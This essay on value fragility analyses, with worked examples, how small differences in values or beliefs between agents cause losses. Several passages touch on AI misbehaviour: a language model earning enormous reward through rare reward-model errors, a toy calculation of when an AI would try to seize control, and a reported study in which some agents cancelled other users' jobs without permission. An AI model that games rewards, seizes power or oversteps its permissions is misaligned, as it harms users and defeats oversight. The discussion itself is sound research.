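Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with the objection to step 2 that Yudkowsky's examples are all a rather specific kind of small difference, since each deletes a value completely. Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and predicts that its value would fall rapidly as random changes accumulated.

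An analogy can't establish the broader claim, because we would first need to know whether human values resemble the thing they are compared to. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, makes the claim sound natural by comparing values to a phone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone 90 percent like your friend. Comparing values to a thermostat setting suggests the opposite, because if you set a thermostat one degree too high, the room is still almost as comfortable as you wanted.

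A difference in values can be small in how the values are described or in the utilities they assign to outcomes. Deleting boredom from a list of a thousand values barely changes the description, but a future that scores highest under the edited list scores near zero under the original, so the difference in utility is enormous. The 2ε bound holds however many options an agent searches, so strong optimisation can't turn a difference that is small on every outcome into a large loss. Value is fragile only if the two utility functions differ greatly on some outcome that the search can reach, even if their descriptions are similar and they agree closely on everyday outcomes.

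Changing a good's weight can have very different results from omitting the good. Suppose a town has £100,000 to spend, and the value of a plan is a × b, where a is the spending on the library and b the spending on the pool, in thousands of pounds. The best plan is to spend £50,000 on each, which gives a value of 2,500. An agent with slightly wrong weights instead maximises a^w × b^(1−w), so it gives the library a share w of the budget.

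| Weight on the library (w) | Split | True value (a × b) | Share of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50/50 | 2,500 | 100% |
| 0.51 | 51/49 | 2,499 | 99.96% |
| 0.6 | 60/40 | 2,400 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 90/10 | 900 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 99/1 | 99 | 4% |
| 1 | 100/0 | 0 | 0% |

Moderately wrong weights do little harm here. Even a weight of 0.1 on the pool preserves a third of the value, but an agent that maximises a alone loses all of it.

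Diminishing returns made the loss from Nadia and Tom's disagreement very small, but they increase the loss from an omission. With linear value, Nadia would lose no more if Tom ignored the library completely than she did when he gave it slightly less weight. With logarithmic value, she lost almost nothing from his slightly different weights, but if he ignored the library she would lose the equivalent of the whole budget, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

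### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study omissions in a more general setting. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute can mean reducing another. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher.

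They prove that if the world eventually settles into a fixed state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If any of a missing attribute were left, the robot could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that does count, and score higher, so the world wouldn't have settled yet.

The size of the loss depends on how low the unrewarded attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best arrangement gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each. Provided the other two can't fall below zero,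 the total is then about 14.1, a loss of 29 percent. In their simulation, which starts with high diversity and wellbeing, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. This happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss has no limit, meaning that for any level of utility, optimising the incomplete goal will eventually push utility below that level if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete goal exactly when, for each level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, gains in some attributes can't keep making up for ever larger losses in another.

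The condition can fail in a linear case. Suppose each unit taken from the pool adds one unit to the library, both units are worth the same, and neither quantity has a limit. The robot can then drain the pool forever without making anyone worse off overall. If each extra unit for the library is worth less than the one before, the damage grows without end.

The theorem is a strong reason to worry about leaving something out of a goal, but it applies to goals that give an attribute no weight. It also requires that the attribute can fall very low. A town can't have fewer than zero swimming pools, but there may be no comparable limit on how much people could suffer.

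### Values learned from the same familiar cases

An omission can go unnoticed if the missing value never affects an ordinary choice. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the blogger Scott Alexander explains how this might happen with happiness. A child hears that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in constant pain is sad. After enough examples, she understands the word "happy". But the examples don't determine whether happiness means being satisfied with your life or feeling a lot of positive emotion, since the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither.

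The two meanings give different answers when we compare countries that do well. Scandinavians give the highest ratings when asked to score their lives from 0 to 10, while Latin Americans report the most positive emotion. Someone who learned the first meaning will say Finland is happier than Costa Rica, and someone who learned the second will say the opposite. Both would say Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They might agree about 99.9 percent of such questions and never discover that they mean different things by "happier".

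Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Religious believers, utilitarians and people who follow strict moral rules all learned from the same everyday cases, so they approve of charity and disapprove of robbing the poor. But they would want very different things if they could rearrange the universe. He compares this to taking a train in the San Francisco Bay Area. Any line will take you from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but later the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

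Philosophers' theories of wellbeing show the same pattern. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider three: wellbeing might consist of good experiences, of getting what you want, or of a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Today, giving people money, education and healthcare usually raises wellbeing on all three theories. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds might create beings who feel constant bliss without friends or knowledge. These beings would be the best thing it could make if wellbeing consists of good experiences, but a terrible waste if wellbeing also requires friendship and knowledge.

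Carlsmith gives classical and negative utilitarians as an example of two very similar groups. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Both would pay for pain relief and malaria nets. But Carlsmith says that with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians an empty one.

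A classical utilitarian can have much more to lose from a negative utilitarian than the reverse. Suppose a blissful universe contains 1,000 units of happiness and one equally weighty unit of suffering. The classical utilitarian rates it 999 and an empty universe 0, while the negative utilitarian rates them −1 and 0. The classical utilitarian would therefore lose 999 units if the negative utilitarian chose the empty universe, but the negative utilitarian would lose only one if the classical utilitarian chose the blissful one. If the blissful universe contained no suffering, the negative utilitarian would have no objection to it. So the same difference in values can lead to a large loss by one agent's values and little or none by the other's.

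### What a larger search does

Alexander took his title from an idea about correlated measurements, but he doubts that the idea fits morality. The person with the strongest grip may not have the strongest arms, but will still have strong arms. A religious believer, by contrast, doesn't regard the utilitarian's ideal universe as a close second best to their own.

Gregory Lewis explains the simpler case in *Why the tails come apart* (2015). Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. About forty times as many people are at least three standard deviations (a measure of spread) above average in intelligence as are at least four above. A few people in the larger group will also be extremely conscientious, and they will be richer than most of the cleverest people. So the richest person is usually not the cleverest.

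For the same reason, two near-aligned agents will usually have different favourites on a long list, though neither necessarily loses much if the other's favourite is chosen. Suppose Nadia's and Tom's ratings of some proposals each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9. On average, Nadia then rates Tom's favourite at 0.9 times the rating he gives it. The ratings below are in standard deviations above the average proposal.

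| Number of proposals | Nadia's rating of her own favourite | Nadia's rating of Tom's favourite | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 10% |

When Tom searches a million proposals instead of 100, Nadia's loss roughly doubles, from a quarter of a standard deviation to a half. But she loses the same share of what she would get by choosing from those proposals herself, and she would much rather have Tom choose from a million than choose from 100 herself. If this were the only effect, strong optimisation by a near-aligned agent would be very good for her.

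Value is fragile only if the correlation fails among the options that score highest. Suppose 1,000 of the million proposals are strange. Nadia's ratings of these have the usual spread, but Tom's are three times as spread out and are unrelated to hers. The correlation across all million proposals is still about 0.9. If Tom picks his favourite from 100 random proposals, it is strange only about 2 percent of the time, and on average it is worth about 2.2 to Nadia. If he picks from all million, his favourite is almost certain to be strange, and on average it is worth no more to her than a proposal chosen at random.

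Steps 3 and 4 of the argument hold in this example only because the strange proposals have this pattern. The correlation between two people's values, measured over everything they might choose, wouldn't show the pattern.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general results about when selecting for higher scores stops yielding higher true value. They treat an option's score as its true value plus an error, and look at the options that score above some threshold as the threshold rises. The outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability falls off more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose the error is independent of the true value. If the error has sufficiently light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected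 options rises without limit. If the error has heavy tails, and much heavier ones than the true value, the average falls back to what it would be with no selection.

Suppose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The light-tailed error follows the same curve. The heavy-tailed error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³.

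| Lowest score accepted | Average true value with light-tailed errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With light tails, a score of 100 most likely comes from a very good option with a large error, because either one alone would have to be far more extreme to produce it. With heavy tails, a single huge error is a far more likely explanation. A moderate threshold is useful in both cases, but raising it from 3 to 100 removes nearly all the benefit when tails are heavy. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) connects this to older work in statistics, which found that one should often disregard an extreme reading when the noise has heavier tails than the signal.

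Developers often build a reward model that predicts how people would rate an answer, then train a language model to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty is supposed to keep the language model where the reward is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The language model can then earn as high an average reward as you like while staying as close as you like to its original behaviour and being no more useful. It almost always behaves normally, but very rarely produces an answer that gets an enormous reward by mistake. If one answer in a million earns ten million points, the average reward rises by ten.

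They then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts from an ordinary chat model roughly followed a bell curve. So did the smaller model's rewards for random strings, but the larger model's results on random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings didn't find any huge rewards either. Using the best string 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, while moving the chat model far from its original behaviour.

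This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors and don't guarantee them. Kwa and colleagues also expect that real errors are not independent of true value. That matters a great deal because, with independent errors, extreme selection can at worst leave Nadia with an average proposal. The reservoir plan was far worse than average for her, because Tom's rating was most wrong where the harm was greatest.

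### How much of the possible value a good future can miss

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a weaker claim than step 5. They argue that most good futures, including many that sound wonderful, would miss most of the value that humanity could have achieved. They give extinction a value of 0 and a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go a value of 1, and they call a future mostly great if its value is above 0.5. A future below 0.5 is worse than a coin toss between extinction and the 99.99th-percentile future, which is a surprising thing to claim about a future full of happy people.

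One reason they give is that value may be more like a product than a sum. A hundred billion happy and free people might still treat conscious computer programs as property, or all live nearly identical lives, and on some moral views either flaw would remove most of the value. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74 but a value of only about 0.07.

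Forethought gives an expected value of about 0.03 for the product of the five factors. The table compares two of its other figures for the product with the results of averaging the same factors.

| | Value as a product | Value as an average |
|---|---|---|
| Median future | 0.009 | 0.5 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |

If value is a product, even a future at the 75th percentile has only about 7 percent of the value of one at the 99.9th, whereas if value is an average, the median future already has more than half. The model shows what follows if goods multiply, but we still need a reason to think they do. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the comparison of a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. The comparison is persuasive for severe depression, but less so for a smaller flaw such as a slightly dull job.

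Their other argument concerns how value grows with resources. On a linear view, using twice as many resources equally well creates twice as much value. They estimate that humanity could reach 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. To come close to the best possible outcome, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way, because they expect the best use to be far better than nearly all others.

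Nadia's linear budget had the same structure, but she lost little from Tom's opposite choice because the two projects were almost equally good. Linear views lead agents to extremes, but much value is lost only if one use of resources is much better than the next. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are all very unequal, and cite a survey in which over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the best possible use of a galaxy, though better evidence would be hard to find.

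Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only some views on which value has a ceiling are more forgiving. On those views, a civilisation could get close to the ceiling while wasting most of its resources. But if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity can affect only a tiny stretch of the curve. Any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch, so such a view is linear in practice.

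If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view treats bad things. Suppose the view scores good and bad separately, each with its own limit, and one flourishing star system gets halfway to the upper limit. By the same standard, one miserable star system gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that filled 10²² star systems and went wrong in one would therefore lose about half the possible value. A more forgiving version subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But if good and bad galaxies almost exactly cancel out, adding one small utopia could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that strange, and conclude that most plausible views are demanding.

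One could also draw the opposite conclusion. As they acknowledge, a linear view implies that a 0.001 percent chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed solar system of happy people. Many readers will find that harder to accept than a strange result about cancelling galaxies. And as with Nadia's budget, the size of a loss depends on what we compare it with. A future that misses most of the possible value can still be vastly better than no future at all.

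### Whether anyone has to optimise that hard

The argument's first step assumes that an agent will look for the best option, but an agent could instead settle for one that is good enough. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the million proposals are strange. Only about 2 percent of the 10,000 proposals in Tom's top 1 percent are strange, so if he picks at random from those, Nadia can expect about 2.4, compared with 0 when he takes his favourite.

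Settling for less works so well here because the strange proposals are concentrated at the very top of Tom's list. It wouldn't help if his values were very different from hers, because someone who wants only paperclips will produce few happy people even with a half-hearted effort. Settling for less also lowers Tom's own rating of the result from about 9.7 to 2.7, so he will want to take his favourite unless he has some other reason to hold back.

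Another possibility is to keep correcting the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about unlimited losses applies to a goal that never changes, and they show that the person can do better by updating the goal as the world changes. Grace makes a similar point about AI systems that gradually become part of society rather than suddenly taking it over. The outcome then depends on how strongly the systems' mistaken values affect society compared with how quickly people can correct those values.

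In a 2025 essay responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith accepts much of the fragility argument but rejects what people often infer from it. The essay is the eighth in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, and he wrote it when he was about to join the AI company Anthropic. He grants that if an AI has long-term goals that aren't exactly right and optimises for them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to us, and he expects that current methods won't get such goals exactly right. But he thinks a safe AI needs to follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and needn't have long-term goals of its own.

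A refusal of this kind concerns the action in front of the agent. Someone who refuses to lie on principle will refuse to tell one lie today even if that means telling five tomorrow, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith argues that such motives can tolerate more error than long-term goals. Image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses even though they make mistakes no person would make, particularly on pictures designed to fool them. Likewise, an AI's idea of obedience could be rather odd and still produce safe behaviour in every situation the AI actually meets.

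Carlsmith concedes that this doesn't remove the danger. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over several years without breaking the law, and every rule is then an obstacle to the AI's goal. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying. This is more likely if it has many easy routes to power, because each rule blocks only some of them. Carlsmith therefore also wants to limit what AIs can do. The stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict how it will behave in situations unlike its training. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people to turn down power, and if we have to do it at all, he wants us to stop as soon as we can.

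## How slightly different agents treat each other

In the examples so far, one agent made the choice and the other had to accept it. When both choose, each agent's best option can depend on what the other will do. A small difference in values can then lead to very different behavior, even if each agent has only two options.

Suppose Nadia runs the town's library and Tom runs its pool. Each submits a budget request, which can be honest or padded. If both are honest, each building gets 3 units of benefit. If both pad, the council stops believing either of them and each building gets 1. If only one pads, that person's building gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each person's building does better if they pad, whatever the other person does, but both buildings do worse when both pad than when both are honest.

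Now suppose each of them adds a fraction α of the other building's benefit to their own. If Tom is honest, honesty gives Nadia 3 + 3α and padding gives her 5, so honesty is better when α is above 2/3. If Tom pads, honesty gives her 5α and padding gives her 1 + α, so honesty is better when α is above 1/4.

| Nadia's α | Best reply if Tom is honest | Best reply if Tom pads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Pad | Pad |
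| 0.25 to 0.67 | Pad | Be honest |
| Above 0.67 | Be honest | Be honest |

Nadia gets 5 from answering honesty with padding. Answering it with honesty gives her 4.98 if her α is 0.66, so she pads, and 5.04 if her α is 0.68, so she is honest.

If Nadia's α is 0.68 and Tom's is 0.66, she will be honest whatever he does, and he will take advantage of that. Compared with both being honest, Tom gains 0.02 and Nadia loses 1.64. This is consistent with the 2ε bound, which applies to Tom's change in values. Lowering his α from 0.68 to 0.66 changes his utility for any outcome by at most 0.1, so by his old values he can lose at most 0.2 by acting on his new ones. Nadia puts the library first and Tom puts the pool first, so their values were never close enough for this bound to limit her loss.

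The change is gentler if both have an α of 0.66 and neither knows who will back down. Each would most like to pad alone, but would rather be honest than have both pad. If both use the same strategy, the only stable arrangement is for each to choose at random, with about a 99 percent chance of being honest.

Beliefs can also change the choice. With an α of 0.5, honesty is the better choice only if the other person has less than a two-thirds chance of being honest. Someone who puts that chance at 60 percent will be honest, while someone with the same values who puts it at 70 percent will pad.

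### Advice from someone who wants slightly more

Suppose Nadia now controls the whole budget and Tom still manages the pool. The pool needs repairs that could cost anything up to £100,000, and Nadia considers every amount equally likely. Tom has inspected the pool and knows the cost. Nadia wants to spend exactly that much, and Tom wants to spend £5,000 more. Each person's loss grows with the square of the difference between the budget and the amount they want. Tom can say whatever he likes about the cost, and Nadia can't check.

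If Nadia believed every figure Tom gave her, he would add £5,000 to the true cost. If she expected this and subtracted £5,000, he would add £10,000. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither person could do better by changing only their own. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium an adviser like Tom reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Nadia can believe such a vague message because Tom could exaggerate only by naming a higher range, which might get him far more money than he wants.

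Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the arithmetic for the case where every amount is equally likely. Measure costs as fractions of £100,000, so that Tom's bias b is 1/20. Nadia responds to each message by budgeting for the middle of its range. Suppose the true cost t is on the border between a range of length L below it and one of length M above it. Tom's two messages would get him t − L/2 or t + M/2, and he wants t + b. He must be indifferent between them, or he would move the border. So his ideal is halfway between the two budgets:

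$$t+b=\frac{(t-L/2)+(t+M/2)}{2},\quad\text{which gives}\quad M=L+4b$$

Each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the shortest has length L₁, their lengths add up to 1 when

$$N L_1+2bN(N-1)=1$$

L₁ must be positive, so N messages are possible only if b is less than 1/(2N(N − 1)). The bias must be below 1/4 for two messages, below 1/12 for three, and below 1/24 for four. Tom's bias of 1/20 therefore allows three. He can tell Nadia that the cost is below £13,300, between £13,300 and £46,700, or above £46,700, and she budgets £6,700, £30,000 or £73,300 accordingly. If his bias were 1/4 or more, she could learn nothing about the cost from what he said.

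The table shows Nadia's typical error (the square root of her average squared error) when Tom's advice is as informative as an equilibrium allows.

| Tom's bias | Number of messages | Typical error if Nadia decides | Error if Tom decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 7 | £5,700 | £1,000 |
| £5,000 | 3 | £12,600 | £5,000 |
| £10,000 | 2 | £17,600 | £10,000 |
| £25,000 | 1 | £28,900 | £25,000 |

Nadia would do better to let Tom set the budget. When his bias b is small, her average squared error is about b/3 if she relies on his advice and b² if he decides. Halving his bias only halves the first error but quarters the second. Tom also does worse when she relies on his advice, and he would be better off if he could prove that he was telling the truth. The outcome can be even worse than in the table, because there is always an equilibrium in which Nadia ignores Tom, so he has no reason to say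 anything useful.

A difference in values can therefore make a difference in belief persist. Suppose the repairs cost £50,000. Tom wants Nadia to budget £55,000, so he sends the top message, and she budgets £73,300. He now thinks she is spending too much. An onlooker might conclude that Nadia cares more about the pool than Tom does, although Tom cares more. Under Aumann's agreement theorem, people with the same starting credences can't go on disagreeing once each knows exactly what the other thinks. The theorem doesn't apply here because Nadia never learns exactly what Tom thinks.

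New information can make this worse even when both sides accept it. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who knows local conditions and advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. When demand is strong, the manager is keener to expand than headquarters is, so learning that demand is strong widens the conflict between them. In Jain and Roy's main example, after a study fully reveals demand, the manager can make five distinctions about local conditions if demand is weak and none if it is strong.

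Real advisers may be more honest than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models Tom's role and told them the true value, their bias and how the payoffs worked. The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias, so anyone who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the truth. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. At a bias of 0.12, on a scale where full revelation scores 1, the models' messages scored 0.82, excluding one model that often broke the required format. The best equilibrium scores 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

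Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments also often reveal more than the theory predicts. One reason may be that people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses advisers who are worse off when they lie, which makes more informative advice possible. But the models' honesty may not be dependable. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. Each exchange also consisted of a single message, so the models never dealt with a reader who had learned to discount what they said.

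### An adviser who differs only in belief

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who has the same goals as the decision-maker but starts with a different belief. Suppose Marcus, an engineer, advises Nadia on how much to spend on repairing a pool, and both want to spend exactly what the repairs cost. Before anyone inspects the pool, he expects them to cost £60,000 and she expects £40,000. They know they disagree, but knowing this doesn't change either estimate. Marcus can survey the pool, and the more effort he puts in, the more likely he is to get a result. He can hide the result from Nadia but can't fake it.

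Suppose Nadia and Marcus each consider a survey exactly as reliable as their own first guess. If the survey puts the cost at £50,000, Nadia's estimate rises to £45,000 and Marcus's falls to £55,000. The gap has halved, but Marcus still wants to spend £10,000 more than Nadia. So he sometimes has a reason to hide evidence, even though they have the same goals.

Suppose Nadia will budget £38,000 if Marcus shows her nothing. He hides a survey that would lower her estimate to £25,000, because it would lower his own only to £35,000, which is closer to £38,000 than to £25,000. But he reveals one that would lower her estimate to £10,000 and his own to £20,000, because he would rather she spent £10,000 too little than £18,000 too much. Nadia budgets £38,000 instead of £40,000 when he shows her nothing because she knows he may be hiding a low figure. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect,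 and it gives Marcus another reason to look for evidence.

An adviser who shared Nadia's expectations but wanted to spend £10,000 more would hide the same surveys, if he were equally likely to have a result. So what an adviser hides can't show whether he differs from her in values or in beliefs, but how hard he works to get a survey result might. Marcus expects Nadia to spend £22,000 too little if he shows her nothing, and £10,000 too little if he shows her a survey. The other adviser expects a survey to cut the shortfall only from £12,000 to £10,000, because it would end her suspicion that he is hiding something but probably wouldn't persuade her to accept his view.

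If effort didn't affect the chance of getting a result, Nadia would do best with an adviser who agreed with her. But when effort matters, Che and Kartik prove that she does better with one whose opinion differs at least a little from hers. If the difference is small, he hides very little evidence, and his extra effort to persuade her is worth more to her than what she loses. A small difference in preferences doesn't necessarily help in the same way. An adviser who differs from her in both opinion and preferences works hardest if he thinks the evidence will support what he already wants.

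This complicates the case for letting Tom set the budget. Tom already knew the cost of the repairs, but someone who still has to find out has less reason to investigate if he will make the decision himself, because he has nobody to persuade.

### When many agents share power

The argument that value is fragile usually concerns a single powerful optimiser. Carlsmith asks whether you would still expect the future to be worth little to you if many agents shared all the power and each had values slightly different from yours.

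There are two simple arguments for saying yes. The agents might bargain so much that they act like one agent with a combined utility function, in which case the original argument applies. Or they might divide the universe and each optimise their own part. If one fills its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, the variety doesn't help someone who values none of them.

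Carlsmith considers two possible reasons why many people nevertheless feel that a balance of power would help. The first is that rivals might stop one another from optimising to the extreme, but he can't find a convincing example, since an agent with rivals still picks the best option available to it. The second is that agents who have to deal with one another might create something healthier than agents who each rule their own territory. He thinks this idea is worth exploring but doesn't see why the result would be better by your values in particular.

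Concern for other agents' values is a clearer source of hope. It works like α in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that cares somewhat about how well things go by your values has a reason to accommodate them. Institutions can have a similar effect even without that concern.

Suppose an AI values control of the world at 100 and a failed attempt to seize it at 0, and has a 30 percent chance of success. An attempt is then worth 30 to it on average, so it will try if it expects a future run by people to be worth 1, but not if people can credibly promise it a future worth 40. An AI that becomes more likely to succeed will need a better offer. Value fragility applies in both directions, so an AI with slightly different values may find our ideal future as worthless as we find its ideal future.

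### What compromise can achieve

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, makes a similar case for bargaining between people, nations and ideologies, arguing that agents competing for power may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. The gain depends on how they value resources. If two equally matched agents value resources linearly, half the resources are worth the same to each as a 50 percent chance of all of them, so compromise saves only the resources that fighting would have used up. If value grows with the square root of resources, each agent gets 71 percent of the maximum value from half the resources, compared with an average of 50 percent from fighting.

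*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) applies this idea to the long-term future. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could take the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted, even if the minority began with little power.

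Agents can also gain by using the same resources to serve both their aims. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Acting alone, each group might make something the other considers nearly worthless.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think gains from trade are unlikely between groups whose values are linear in resources and who each have a very specific view of how best to use those resources. Similar groups may even have less to offer each other than dissimilar ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably make a better deal with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship can serve both gods.

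Nadia and Tom's linear budget for the library and the pool is an extreme case. They rank the possible splits in opposite orders, so they cannot gain by trading, but they also have very little to lose. Annie and Bob are worse off if each thinks worshipping the wrong god is worthless.

Compromise also creates an opportunity for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. *Convergence and Compromise* calculates how much damage this could do. If agents spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats, and bad things matter as much as good ones, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value. If bad things matter a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing. Even threats that nobody carries out could transfer resources from people who refuse to make threats to people who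 are willing to.

The argument for compromise therefore works only if some people with power want what is actually good, agreements hold, threats are rare, and majorities don't ban things that only minorities value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that very advanced AI could make contracts reliable and find more deals, but they worry that power will be too concentrated for the right minority to take part in the bargaining. MacAskill once thought that a surviving humanity would achieve less than 1 percent of the possible value on average. The arguments in the essay, including the one about trade, raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

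### One agent for everyone or one each

Agents also have to find the deals that would benefit them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this when several users' requests compete for a scarce resource but leave room for compromise. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The table shows Claude Opus 5's average results in three of the four settings.

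| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic, with details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

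In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Some of the failures looked like conflict. In the computing task, agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it. A bigger problem was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent.

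These results don't show how much harm different goals do, because separate agents also start with different information. In at least 94 percent of completed group booking runs, a teammate had sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had the message in front of it in only 47 to 67 percent. Agents with identical goals could make the same mistake. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings and made Opus 5 agents read their messages before paying, 73 percent of the reruns met the request, compared with 46 percent without that change.

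Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success at the clinic from 71 to 95 percent across all scenarios, above the shared agent's 84 percent. In the computing task, teams of Claude agents with four or eight users also overtook the shared agent once they had a leader with no jobs of its own and instructions to create as much value as possible. But when people's agents meet by chance, there may be nobody to appoint a leader.

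## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from beliefs

Omar wrote the prescription because of a belief, and Lena wrote the same one because of a value. Watching them treat a few more patients might reveal this difference. But two agents can differ in both values and beliefs and still agree on every choice we could offer them.

Suppose a friend offers Iris and Karl small bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Karl thinks the chance of rain is 2/3, and a dollar is worth the same to him in any weather. Iris thinks the chance is 1/2, but she sells ice cream, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her on a wet day, when she earns almost nothing. If a bet pays x dollars in the rain and y dollars otherwise (either can be negative), its expected utility is

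$$\text{Iris: } \tfrac12\cdot 2x+\tfrac12\,y = x+\tfrac12\,y \qquad\qquad \text{Karl: } \tfrac23\,x+\tfrac13\,y$$

Iris's figure is always one and a half times Karl's, so they accept and refuse the same bets. Both will risk $10 to win $6 if it rains, and neither will risk $13 for the same prize. Someone who saw all their bets could work out that a wet-day dollar counts for twice as much in their decisions as a dry-day dollar, but not why, because each row of this table fits the bets equally well.

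| Credence in rain | Worth of a wet-day dollar, in dry-day dollars |
|---|---|
| 1% | 198 |
| 50% (Iris) | 2 |
| 67% (Karl) | 1 |
| 90% | 0.22 |

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the recipe for any finite number of states. Let p(s) be the agent's credence in state s, and u(s, x) the utility of prize x in that state. Choose any positive number a(s) for each state, multiply the credence by it, divide the utility by it, and rescale the credences so that they add up to 1:

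$$p'(s)=\frac{p(s)\,a(s)}{\sum_t p(t)\,a(t)},\qquad u'(s,x)=\frac{u(s,x)}{a(s)}$$

When we multiply the new credence by the new utility, a(s) cancels. Every expected utility is divided by the same total, so the options keep the same order. Setting a to 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather turns Iris's credences and utilities into Karl's.

Economists call Iris's utility state-dependent because the worth of a prize to her depends on which state occurs. We also can't tell from the bets how she feels about rain itself. She can't change the weather, so loving or dreading rain changes the expected utility of every bet by the same amount.

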